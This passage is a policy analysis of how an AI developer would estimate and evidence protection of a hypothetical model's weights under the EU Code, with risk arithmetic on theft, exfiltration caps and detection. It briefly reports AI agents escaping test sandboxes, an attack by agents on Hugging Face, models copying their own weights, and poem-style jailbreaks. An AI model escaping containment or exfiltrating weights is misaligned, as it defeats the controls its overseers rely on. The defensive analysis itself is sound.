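However, a state might not do much additional harm with some of the models it stole. A government with its own weapons programme has little need for Alder's help to make a known pathogen, so assessors can reasonably worry less about states when the risk is biological weapons. Stolen copies could still leak or reach an ally, though. This argument is weak for cyberattacks, because a state could use a capable hacking model immediately.

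The main objection to including states among the thieves is that companies can't stop them. Even well-defended organisations have failed to, including several American intelligence agencies, according to RAND. If the EU Code accepted a model's risk only when its weights were secure against every state, Alder's developer would have to stop work until somebody made SL5 possible, while competitors not bound by the rule could continue.

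According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*, Anthropic's original policy acknowledged that one company might not be able to protect against state-level attackers, and expected governments to help as the dangers became clear. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it would fall behind and safety would suffer. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example of a protection this affected. Anthropic has an interest in that argument, since it would have lost out by pausing, but any developer that was the only one bound by such a rule would face the same problem.

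Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also write, in *AI Security Priorities*, that AI companies face threats from states that "exceed what any single company can address alone". They asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. The leaders ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important, and no company can carry that out. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. That is more reason for caution about its advice on testing and audits than about its advice on what governments should do.

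The objection is strong against SL5, the only level RAND called impossible, and much weaker against SL4. SL4, which covers the standard operations of state hackers, would require large sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and a company may not be able to reach it quickly. Still, a rule could require protection against a state's routine attempts without requiring a company to defeat a billion-dollar operation. Experts disagree about how much that would take. Some told RAND that its SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, and others said that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

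A developer can include the chance of state theft in its risk estimate while admitting that its protection won't stop a state, a distinction both sides also tend to miss. Suppose Alder's 2% chance of theft covers only gangs and insiders, and a theft would be equally harmful whoever carried it out. If states add 3 percentage points, the total risk rises from 3 to 6 in 100,000, which is within Alder's limit of 10. If they add 8 points, the total is 11, which is over the limit. The developer then has to improve its protection, change the model or keep Alder in-house because the total risk is too high. A rule that required protection against all states would have stopped Alder in both cases.

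### What the EU Code leaves open

The glossary doesn't define "expected threat actors". A signatory could read the phrase as covering anyone it expects to try, or only those it expects to have a real chance of success. Under either reading, a signatory with one of the world's most capable models has little justification for leaving out states, which have both the motive and the skill to steal it. It is less clear whether the phrase covers states when a model is well behind the leaders, because a state might not bother to steal it.

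It is also unclear how well the protection has to work. The Security Goal specifies the attackers that the measures are "intended to protect against", and the measures must be "appropriate" to meet that goal. Alder's developer might name states as attackers but claim only to make theft slower and more expensive for them. The AI Office could accept that as an honest goal or decide that the developer hasn't met it.

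This gives developers a reason to leave out states. The Model Report has to explain how the protection meets the goal, so a developer that names states must account for every weakness against them. Naming only gangs and insiders makes the report easier to write. The AI Office can counter this by asking any signatory that leaves out states why it doesn't expect them to try to steal the weights.

The EU Code also allows developers to introduce protection in stages "in line with the increase in model capabilities". A signatory could name states as a threat now and add the harder measures as its models improve. Using this as a general extension would stretch the text, because the timetable follows the model's abilities, and Alder already has the ability that makes it worth protecting. The Model Report must also describe any new security measures the developer intends to adopt for models it is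 developing over the next six months, so the AI Office would see at least part of the plan.

The EU Code doesn't say which states count as expected attackers either, and nothing in it exempts a developer's own government. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to copy the weights in secret, but warns that protecting them will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. A signatory might reasonably hesitate to name its own government in a report to the AI Office, but if it has grounds to expect that government to make an unauthorised copy, leaving it out would make the Security Goal incomplete.

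## Showing that the weights are protected

Once Alder's developer has named the attackers it means to stop, it has to show that its protection would stop them, because its estimate of a 2% chance of theft depends on this. Outsiders can't inspect its servers. The developer may not notice a theft either, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so a lack of detected thefts could be due to good protection or poor monitoring.

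Several kinds of evidence could support the claim that nobody can copy Alder's weights to another machine without a colleague's approval. A written policy is evidence that the company has such a rule. The storage system's settings are better evidence because they determine whether the software enforces the rule, at least on the day someone checks them. Six months of logs would show whether staff bypassed the rule when they were in a hurry. A test in which skilled people tried and failed to copy the weights without approval would be stronger still.

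How much such a test proves depends on who carries it out. If the Security Goal covers ten professionals with several months and €1 million, the failure of two consultants after a week is weak evidence that the developer meets it. Their failure is also no evidence about copies they didn't attack. The developer may guard Alder well in its own building while a cloud company that also hosts the model guards it badly.

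### The measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 of the EU *Code of Practice* lists the security measures that signatories must take to meet their Security Goal. Each entry pairs an objective, such as preventing unauthorised access to the weights during use, with a way to achieve it. Much of the appendix concerns "unreleased" weights. That term is ambiguous in California's law but clearer here, because Commitment 6 requires protection until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Alder's weights therefore need protection after launch as well as before.

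The first group covers what any careful company should do, including requiring multifactor logins, filtering phishing emails, setting rules for portable drives and regularly updating software. Good results are only weak evidence that a developer guards its weights well, but bad results matter more, because a developer that is months behind on updates is probably not managing the harder measures well either.

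Signatories must keep a secure internal register of every device and location that stores a copy of the weights. There can be many copies, because training saves versions along the way, testers keep versions with the refusals removed, and a hosting company has its own. An auditor can better check the register by searching a sample of machines for weights and looking up each copy found, because checking only the registered copies would miss any that were left out. Signatories must also control access to every device that stores weights, with an alert when somebody copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. The developer can test the alert by copying a dummy file to such a device and timing the response.

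Encryption makes a copy of the weights useless to anyone without the key. The appendix specifies at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores them apart from the rest of the computer. An attacker is unlikely to break encryption of that strength, and would look for a person or program that can use the key. The most useful evidence is therefore a list of the people and programs that can decrypt Alder's weights, with a log of each time they did.

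An ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Signatories may decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only in memory that doesn't keep its contents. They must also use confidential computing "as appropriate". Gekker and colleagues describe this as running the model in an isolated area of the processor, which shields the weights from the rest of the system. Even an administrator of the host machine shouldn't be able to read them.

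Confidential computing hardware can also issue a cryptographic proof that a particular program is running in the protected area, a process called attestation. A customer or regulator can verify the proof without entering the building or seeing the weights. The proof only identifies the program, so someone still has to review the code for flaws that could leak the weights.

Confidential computing is not yet routine for large models. Microsoft is working with OpenAI to use it for models in service, and Amazon is doing the same with Anthropic, but Gekker and colleagues describe the gap between demonstrations and production systems as substantial. No common standard exists for checking attestations from different makers' hardware. Most of the work also concerns running finished models, so it does little to protect the copies on a developer's training machines. The isolation that keeps out a thief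 may also prevent security teams from seeing what happened during an incident.

Signatories must allow only staff who need access into data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and must inspect these sites for unauthorised people and devices. If Alder runs in a rented data centre, its developer will need the landlord's records to show that this is done.

The next group in the appendix covers interfaces, the routes by which people and software reach the weights. Signatories must authorise only the people and software that need access, and recheck the list at least every six months. A security team must review any software with access, or signatories can use automated reviews as strict as those for their other sensitive code. They also harden the interfaces to make the weights more difficult to copy, for example by limiting how much data can come out. They must keep down the number of people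 who can reach the weights without using a hardened interface.

That number is easy to report and compare from year to year, but it can mislead. Suppose Alder's developer says only 12 people have such access. If five administrators can add themselves to the list, the true figure is closer to 17. An assessor should ask who can change the permissions as well as who holds them.

The rules on insiders extend background checks to people like those administrators. The checks cover employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain it, and those who could reach the systems that manage access. A background check looks at a person's past, so it won't reveal that somebody accepted a bribe after joining. The appendix partly addresses this with staff training on recognising insider threats and periodic "personnel integrity testing", though it doesn't describe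 the testing.

Signatories must also run models inside sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop a model from copying its own weights out. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped test environments this year, so a diagram of the sandbox isn't much evidence that it works. A developer would provide better evidence by having its most capable model try to escape, under close supervision, and reporting the results.

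### Who checks the measures

The last part of Appendix 4 covers assurance, the checks that give a developer grounds to believe its measures work. Signatories must frequently red-team their networks and premises, pay outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems, install tools that detect intruders on all networks and devices, and keep a security team to respond to alerts. They must also give outsiders a secure way to report problems.

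The Code requires outside review of a developer's security only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The developer makes that judgement, and a weak security team may not recognise its own weakness. The Code is stricter about tests of what a model can do, in which outside evaluators must normally take part. This is odd, because outsiders have far less chance of judging security for themselves.

A developer that does hire reviewers has to check that they are independent. The glossary defines an independent external party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A security firm that earned most of its income from Alder's developer would presumably fail this test, even if its staff were excellent.

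Internal checks can also be somewhat independent. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory assigns somebody to assure its board, or a similar body, that its risk management is adequate. One way to satisfy the measure is to give the job of monitoring risk to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. This matters for the weights because researchers usually want easier access to them, and somebody who isn't responsible for the research schedule has to be able to refuse.

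A failed test should also lead to action. If a red team copied a dummy version of Alder's weights out of the building three months after launch, the developer would have reason to think its 2% estimate was too low. Measure 7.6 requires it to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Fixing the vulnerability would not show how long it had existed.

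### Substitutes and the Model Report

Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace any of the listed methods, for example because of how its computer systems are organised, if the substitute achieves the same objective. If its chips don't support confidential computing, Alder's developer could instead run Alder on dedicated machines without remote administration and require two people to be present for maintenance. It would have to explain in the Model Report how this prevents unauthorised access to the weights while the model is running.

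The words "as appropriate" may let the developer avoid that explanation by arguing that confidential computing isn't appropriate for Alder, so leaving it out doesn't depart from the list. But this argument would help it little, because Measure 7.3 separately requires the report to describe the Security Goal, all the security measures, and how those measures meet the goal. The description must cover how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance. If nothing protects the weights during use, the developer will have trouble explaining how it meets the goal.

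Measure 7.3 sets a lower standard of evidence for security than for a model's abilities. For capability tests, the signatory must provide all relevant results, explain how it scored them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For security, it must describe and justify its measures, but the text doesn't specifically mention logs, red-team results or failed tests. Measure 7.4 partly makes up for this by requiring available reports from external parties, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

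Signatories must keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management and provide them to the AI Office on request. An assessor at Alder's developer should therefore keep the test results together with the claims they support, even if only the claims go into the report. A good entry on encryption would list who can use the keys, who last tried to misuse them in a test, and the result.

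### Sizing a limit on what can leave

Output limits are one of the few measures whose effect a developer can estimate with simple arithmetic. In an example with invented numbers, Alder's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, and the developer caps the data leaving the servers that hold them at 20 gigabytes a day. An intruder with access to the weights would need 100 days to send out a full copy, even if he used the whole allowance. If he could compress the copy to a tenth of its size without spoiling it, he would need only 10 days.

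The delay is useful only if somebody notices him during it. Let $W$ be the size of the weights, $k$ the number of times smaller he can make the copy, $L$ the daily cap and $d$ the chance that the security team notices him on any one day. The days he needs, $T$, and the chance that he finishes unnoticed, $U$, are:

$$T = \frac{W}{k \cdot L} \qquad U = (1-d)^T$$

If the team has a 5% chance of noticing him each day, the results are as follows.

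| Daily cap | Size of the copy | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB | 2,000 GB | 100 | 0.6% |
| 20 GB | 200 GB | 10 | 60% |
| 5 GB | 200 GB | 40 | 13% |
| 2 GB | 200 GB | 100 | 0.6% |

A cap that looks very safe for the full-size weights is therefore poor protection against theft of a smaller copy. The developer should base the cap on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that weights can be compressed far more than usual practice suggests, so the tenfold figure may be too low for a cautious estimate.

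Lowering the cap to 2 gigabytes a day would restore the 100 days, but the cap must also leave room for customers' answers. If those come to nearly 5 gigabytes a day, the developer can't set the cap below 5 and can improve detection instead. Raising the daily chance of noticing an intruder from 5% to 10% cuts the intruder's chance of finishing unnoticed over 40 days from 13% to about 1.5%.

The 5% daily chance of detection is the weakest number in this calculation, but the developer can test it. A red team could send dummy data out within the cap, without warning the security staff, and see whether they react. If ten separate exercises of ten days each went unnoticed, the 5% would be hard to believe, because at that rate all ten would go unnoticed only 0.6% of the time. A real intruder might hide better than the red team, so the developer should assume a lower chance of detection than the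 exercises suggest.

The calculation also applies only to data that passes through the cap. A portable drive would bypass the cap, and so would a second copy of Alder on a server without a limit, which is one reason the register matters. Somebody also has to check who can raise the cap. The result is the chance that an intruder who has reached the weights escapes notice, so the developer still needs a separate estimate of how likely an intruder is to reach them.

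### What outsiders can check

A company can point to certificates for standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI. A certificate is evidence that somebody outside the company examined how it manages its risks, within a stated scope. That scope may include the customer-facing service but not the research computers that hold Alder's weights. Neither standard tests whether ten professionals with €1 million could copy a model, so an assessor should ask for the scope and the auditor's findings before giving much credit for a certificate.

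More specific standards exist, such as RAND's security levels, but an auditor needs a way to apply them. Gekker and colleagues write that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether companies comply with AI security standards, and that reliable tools don't yet exist for many attacks specific to AI. Irregular has a commercial interest in audits, so these claims call for some caution, but the gap they describe is plausible given how deeply RAND's interviewees disagreed about the higher levels.

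Independent ratings usually depend on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, for example, could tell from a company's published framework that it left out part of the company's risk model. A rater working this way can mark Alder's developer down for not naming the attackers it excludes, but can't find an unregistered copy of the weights. The rater may also give a developer with mediocre security a better mark than one with good security, if the first describes its security well and the second says little.

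In April 2026, a group of US senators sent letters to Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI, with nine questions to answer by 20 May. They asked how the companies guard against Chinese espionage and insiders, whether they can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they have policies for notifying the government of threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs and how many have privileged access to weights "or weight-adjacent assets", according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

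The question about access would be more useful if it covered everyone who can reach the weights. The senators could learn something about the protection from the total number of these people and how it changes over time. The number of Chinese nationals among them is a poor substitute, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit or blackmail an employee of any nationality.

On 30 September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to model weights, and asked what cybersecurity measures the companies have in place to prevent such theft. None of the companies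 immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. They could decline to answer Khanna, who can't issue a subpoena on his own because he is in the minority party.

Full answers to Khanna's questions would give assessors a count of theft attempts covering several developers, which they badly lack. Assessors would need to read the count carefully, because a company can report only the attempts it noticed. The developer with the best monitoring might report the most and look the least secure. The questions also concern theft of the weights themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained repeatedly that Chinese companies train their own models on the answers of American ones, but that is a different problem because it doesn't require breaking into a server.

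### Evidence that would help a thief

Developers have a good reason not to publish much of this. Alder's daily cap, the places that hold copies, the chance of detection and the weaknesses a red team found last month would help someone plan a theft. An attacker could even use a precise list of measures to work out which ones the developer had left out. But if developers could withhold everything on these grounds, nobody outside could judge whether the weights were well protected.

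Developers can report in confidence to a regulator. Measure 7.7 of the EU Code requires signatories to give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except where national security laws that apply to them require redactions. The regulator can then challenge the evidence, but a collection of such reports would be a valuable target for spies. The Code allows for delivery through a "sufficiently secure channel", but the AI Office would then have to guard the contents about as well as the developers do. It also needs staff who can tell whether a red-team report is sound or merely reassuring.

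Another option is for auditors to read the evidence on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions, as Illinois will allow from 2028. This leaves fewer copies of the sensitive material, but everyone else has to trust the auditors. Gekker and colleagues note that the United States created a public body to oversee financial auditors after the failures at Enron and WorldCom. The licensed reviewers in the proposed FRONTIER Act would be a step towards similar oversight. A licence would give more assurance if the licensing body sometimes repeated an audit itself and compared the results.

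Auditors also need something better than a checklist, because a developer can have a register, encryption and background checks and still lose its weights through a route that nobody listed. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear regulators moved from checking compliance towards inspecting according to risk, another precedent that Gekker and colleagues cite. Auditors who did the same at Alder would spend less time confirming that every listed measure exists and more on the few routes by which a gang could most easily reach the weights.

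Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Model Reports, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and protections, but only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. If each developer decides for itself what to remove, the results will be hard to compare. The European Commission has described a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. This taskforce could agree on a common format.

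A summary can be informative without helping a thief much. Alder's developer could publish that its Security Goal covers gangs and insiders but not states, and that an outside firm with a stated budget spent three months trying to copy the weights. It could name the firm and say whether the attempt succeeded, whether the test covered the copies held by its hosting company, and by what date it had fixed every serious flaw. The cap, the locations and the method of attack would stay in the confidential report. Attackers would learn that gangs would struggle to steal the weights, which might deter some of them. They would also learn that the developer doesn't claim to stop states, but a state would probably have assumed that already.

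## Estimating the risk with theft included

Alder's developer has a figure from its tests for what thieves could do with the weights, and its security team can say which attackers would struggle to steal them. To complete its estimate, the developer still has to choose a probability of theft and combine it with this information. Signatories of the EU Code have to do this in some form, because they must estimate the probability and severity of each risk.

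### The record of thefts

There are hardly any known thefts on which to base the probability. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The closest thing to one since then happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models on its servers for other businesses.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered someone using its internal credentials without permission. Its bulletin reported no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). On 24 October, attackers got into its development machines through a breach at an outside cloud company. Fireworks updated its statement in November, and Yam News's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) lists some customers' incomplete model weights among what the intruders reached.

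It is unclear which intrusion exposed the weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, links "partially created" models to the first intrusion. A news report by Inc. Russia (2026) describes the second intrusion, then lists weights among the losses.

None of these reports identifies the models or establishes that the intruders got a working copy. Because Fireworks specialises in open models, the weights may well have been customers' adapted versions of models that anybody can download. Cursor, an affected customer that makes a coding tool, said it lost records of coding sessions and some credentials, and the account in Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) doesn't mention weights. The incident probably shouldn't count as the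 theft of a closed frontier model, but it is a useful warning about timing, because about a month passed between a bulletin that found no access to models and a statement that listed weights among what was affected.

In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz showed that they could reach customers' private models on three hosting services, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core (TechTarget, *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, 2024). This was a demonstration, and the companies fixed the flaws. After the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reported no theft of weights, but the company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. An estimate for Alder should therefore cover every company that holds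 a copy of the weights.

Weights can also leak without a break-in. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within weeks somebody had posted them online. For a risk assessment, a leak like this is the same as a theft, because strangers end up with a copy that the developer can't recall.

### Stolen accounts and copied answers

People also use the word "theft" for stolen access to a model, which belongs elsewhere in the estimate. The security industry calls this LLMjacking. Criminals steal the keys that a company's software uses to call a hosted model, then run the model at the company's expense or sell the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes research by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant on a reseller that offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. One supplier of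 stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

Fireworks believed its attackers wanted money and may have planned to sell this kind of access, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. A thief with this access never has the weights. The model still runs on the provider's servers, any filters there still apply, and the provider can cancel the key. This risk should therefore be counted as part of the risk from the hosted service. It could be substantial for a product such as Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic relaxes some blocks for vetted customers and someone who stole one of their keys might get the relaxed version.

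The other problem is distillation, which means copying a model by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the replies. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

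*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that it is hard to stop others from copying a model by training on its answers. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. OpenAI was reportedly answering over 2 billion queries a day in 2025, so a campaign of that size would be about 0.15% of one day's traffic. Copiers also hide their questions among harmless ones and route them through networks of other machines. Rescorla, an internet security engineer, adds that DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model doesn't describe training on OpenAI's answers, although it acknowledges that the training data may have included some AI-generated text.

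Distillation produces a different model with its own weights, and the copier learns only from the answers the hosted service gives. Someone who distilled Alder would probably get much of its general skill in chemistry but few of the answers its filters block, whereas someone who stole the weights would get all of both. Encryption and access controls on the servers do nothing against distillation, but limits on customers' use can help.

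Attempts at distillation seem to be common, so a developer that counted them as weight theft would estimate the probability of theft to be near 1 and might then spend its money on the wrong defence. It should count distillation as part of the risk from the hosted service or estimate it separately.

### A figure for the chance of theft

There is no accepted figure for the chance that somebody steals a given model's weights. RAND judged which methods each class of attacker could carry out, but those judgments don't give the chance that an attacker will succeed against a particular model this year.

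The lack of known thefts sets a loose upper limit on the yearly chance of theft. Suppose five companies have each guarded a model worth stealing for three years without a known theft. If the chance of theft were 18% a year at each company, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no thefts in those 15 company-years. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates above 18%, or above 36% if the public hears about only half of all thefts. To show that the rate was below 2%, the five companies would each have to go about 30 years without a theft.

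A common rule of thumb for events that haven't happened yet is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Here that gives 1 in 17, or about 6% a year. The rule treats all five companies alike and assumes that thieves will try no harder than before. Alder's 2% is compatible with the record, but the developer would need stronger evidence to justify it.

A developer can get some of the numbers for this estimate from its own tests. Suppose it expects 50 serious attempts a year, and its red-team results suggest that 1 intruder in 125 would reach the weights. In the output calculation, an intruder who reached the weights had a 13% chance of getting a compressed copy out unnoticed under the 5-gigabyte daily cap. Each attempt then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so the yearly chance of theft is about 5%. The 50 and the 1 in 125 are invented, and a real developer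 would find both hard to estimate. But an auditor can question each of them, which is difficult when the developer gives only a final figure such as 2%.

The number of attempts may be rising. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, insure against them, or sell related technology. Most reported large increases in breaches in October 2026, many of them between 30% and 100% compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* (2026) links the rise to AI tools that reduce the skill attackers need and let them attack many targets at once.

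These figures alone don't justify doubling the estimated chance of theft. Most of the companies in the survey sell security services, mainly to ordinary businesses, which are easier to break into than a leading AI developer. Defenders also have the new tools. Microsoft issued its largest-ever software update in the same period, and Claude had apparently helped find many of the flaws it fixed. Still, if serious attempts on Alder doubled and its defences stayed the same, its chance of theft would rise from 5% to about 10%. An estimate set once a year could be badly out of date before the next review.

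### Adding up the risk

With a figure of 5%, Alder's developer can go back to the sum it used at the start:

$$R = h + p \cdot s$$

The yearly risk through the hosted service, $h$, is 1 in 100,000, and the extra risk once thieves have the weights, $s$, is 100 in 100,000. With the chance of theft, $p$, at 5%, the total risk, $h + ps$, is 6 in 100,000, which is within the developer's limit of 10 in 100,000. Theft accounts for 5 of the 6, or 83%.

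The developer can use the sum to decide where to spend money.

| Change | $h$ | $p$ | $s$ | Total risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 100 | 6 | |
| Safeguards ten times better | 0.1 | 5% | 100 | 5.1 | 15% |
| Half the chance of theft | 1 | 2.5% | 100 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Half the harm after a theft | 1 | 5% | 50 | 3.5 | 42% |

Halving the chance of theft removes much more risk than making the filters and account checks ten times better. Filtering the training data might halve the harm after a theft, if it made the stolen model less useful to an amateur, and it would probably also reduce the risk from the hosted service a little. On these figures, theft accounts for most of the risk when its yearly chance is above 1%. Below that, the developer should put its effort into the safeguards.

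A developer that calculates risk one year at a time, starting again from zero each January, will miss how it builds up. If the chance of theft is 5% a year, the chance of at least one theft over three years is 14%. A stolen copy stays stolen, so the risk in the third year includes thefts from the first two. If Alder stays equally dangerous, its total risk is 6 in the first year, 10.75 in the second and about 15 in the third. It is over the developer's limit by the second year even though its security hasn't worsened.

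The harm after a theft may also shrink with time, because the best open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Once people can download a model that gives the same help with a pathogen as Alder does, stealing Alder adds little. If that happens after a year, the figure for the third year greatly overstates what theft adds. General benchmarks aren't enough to tell when open models will match Alder on a particular danger, because their developers may have filtered the relevant material out of the training data. To find out, Alder's developer would have to remove the open models' refusals and test them on the same tasks.

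### How the thief changes the harm

The calculation so far uses one figure for the harm after a theft, but that harm depends heavily on what the thief does with the weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, describes access to the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND makes a more cautious claim, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), that in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Even in those cases, different thieves would want the model for different reasons.

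Suppose Alder's 5% covers three kinds of thief. A state would most likely keep the model to itself, and it may not need help with a known pathogen. A criminal gang would sell copies or access to whoever paid. A disgruntled insider might post the weights online, where anybody could use them. The developer might estimate the harm from each separately.

| Thief | Chance of theft in a year | Harm after the theft | Added risk |
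|---|---|---|---|
| State that keeps the weights | 3% | 20 | 0.6 |
| Gang that sells them | 1.5% | 160 | 2.4 |
| Insider who publishes them | 0.5% | 400 | 2.0 |
| Total | 5% | | 5.0 |

The total risk is the same as before, but the priorities change. States commit 60% of the thefts in this example yet account for only 12% of the risk from theft. Halving the chance of state theft would reduce Alder's total risk from 6 to 5.7. Halving the chance that an insider publishes the weights would reduce it to 5, even though such a leak is a sixth as likely as state theft.

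The state's figure is above zero because a state can lose the weights too. If there is a 5% chance that its copy ends up online, where the harm would be 400, that risk accounts for the full 20. An assessor who thought the chance was 25% would have to use 100 for the state.

These figures apply only to biological weapons. For a model good at hacking, the top row of the table could become the most important. The sum also leaves out some harms. Gekker and colleagues warn that an adversary who stole the weights could erase years of technological advantage and worsen the race between countries. *Certified Safe* calls the theft of a future American model with military uses potentially disastrous. A government would reasonably care about these harms, but they aren't part of the risk of a biological attack, so an assessor who wants to count them should estimate them separately instead of inflating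 the biological figure.

The evidence on gangs is mixed. Criminals already make money from stolen keys without needing their own computing hardware, but to sell the use of a stolen frontier model, they would have to run it somewhere. That may make the weights less attractive to an ordinary gang, but it wouldn't deter one that had a buyer for them.

### Whether to assume the weights are gone

The analysis so far depends on a probability of theft between 0, which ignores theft, and 1, which assumes it. People who favour assuming theft have three main reasons, some stronger than others.

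They point out that theft is irreversible, just as Rescorla notes that nobody can "unrelease" a published model. This is a good reason to calculate the risk over several years, as in Alder's case, and perhaps to set a lower limit. But irreversibility affects how bad a theft would be, which the calculation already includes, and doesn't make theft more likely.

They also argue that nobody knows the chance of theft. That is largely true, but an unknown probability need not be high. Suppose Alder's developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is 2% and a 20% chance that it is 30%. The average is 7.6%, which gives a total risk of 8.6. The developer would be wrong to report a risk of 3 because 2% is its best guess, since the total rises in proportion to the chance of theft and the 30% case raises the average. A cautious regulator might go further and use 30%, which gives a total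 of 31, well over the limit, but even that does not assume theft is certain.

For some models, a realistic estimate of the probability of theft could be close to 1. If a leading state had a 20% chance of stealing a model each year, the chance that it would succeed within five years would be 67%. Assuming that the model will be stolen would then overstate the probability of theft over that period by less than a factor of two.

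The argument from secrecy seems stronger, because the developer holds most of the evidence and wants to release the model. If it privately believed the chance of theft was 15%, which would put Alder over the limit, it could write 8% instead, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove otherwise. If the rule set the chance at 100%, the developer would have no estimate to understate. The result would depend on what the model can do without its safeguards, which outside evaluators can test. They can also get that wrong, but there would be one disputed number instead of two.

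However, assuming theft gives weight protection no credit and removes a reason to keep the weights private. Alder scores 101 with its weights well guarded, and it would score about the same if its developer posted them on the internet. If such a rule prevented Alder's release, the developer would keep it in-house, where it would still need guarding. The public would lose the benefits of the hosted service even if the weights were very unlikely to be stolen.

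*Certified Safe* would deal with secrecy differently, by requiring a developer to show that a model was reasonably safe before going ahead. Requiring approval before training could protect against theft, because the developer would have to demonstrate its security before the dangerous weights exist. The regulator could then demand evidence of that security instead of assuming the weights could be stolen, but it would have to judge a model that nobody had tested yet.

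A regulator could also set a high default and let developers lower it with evidence. If the default were 20%, Alder would start with a total of 21 and fail. Its developer could then submit red-team results, a list of people with access and an independent auditor's findings. If these persuaded the regulator to accept 5%, the total would fall to 6 and Alder would pass. A developer that had poor security or refused to share its evidence would still have a total of 21. Developers would again get credit for security, but only after somebody else had checked it. The regulator would have to choose the default without much data, but a wrong default does less damage when good evidence can change the result.

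Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether outsiders can check weight protection well enough to trust a low estimate of the probability of theft. If a regulator can see and test the unredacted evidence, assuming theft ignores useful information, but if the only evidence is the developer's word, a high estimate is hard to dispute. The Fireworks case supports some caution about early statements, even from a company that appears to have been reporting in good faith.

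### If the safeguards were weak to begin with

Rescorla doubts that safeguards on a hosted model stop most misuse, a premise both sides share. He calls the safeguards "modestly effective" and describes an arms race in which simple tricks, such as rewriting a forbidden request as a poem, have worked on a variety of models. He concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical, since they can turn to open models.

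Suppose he is right about Alder's filters, and the risk through the hosted service is 60 instead of 1. Theft would then add only about 40, because most people who could do harm with a stolen copy could already do it through the service. With a 5% chance of theft, the total is 62, about 3% of it from theft. If the assessment assumed theft, the total would be 100. The argument over $p$ would hardly matter, because Alder would be far over its limit either way. Better server security would reduce the risk very little until the developer had fixed the filters or removed the ability from the model.

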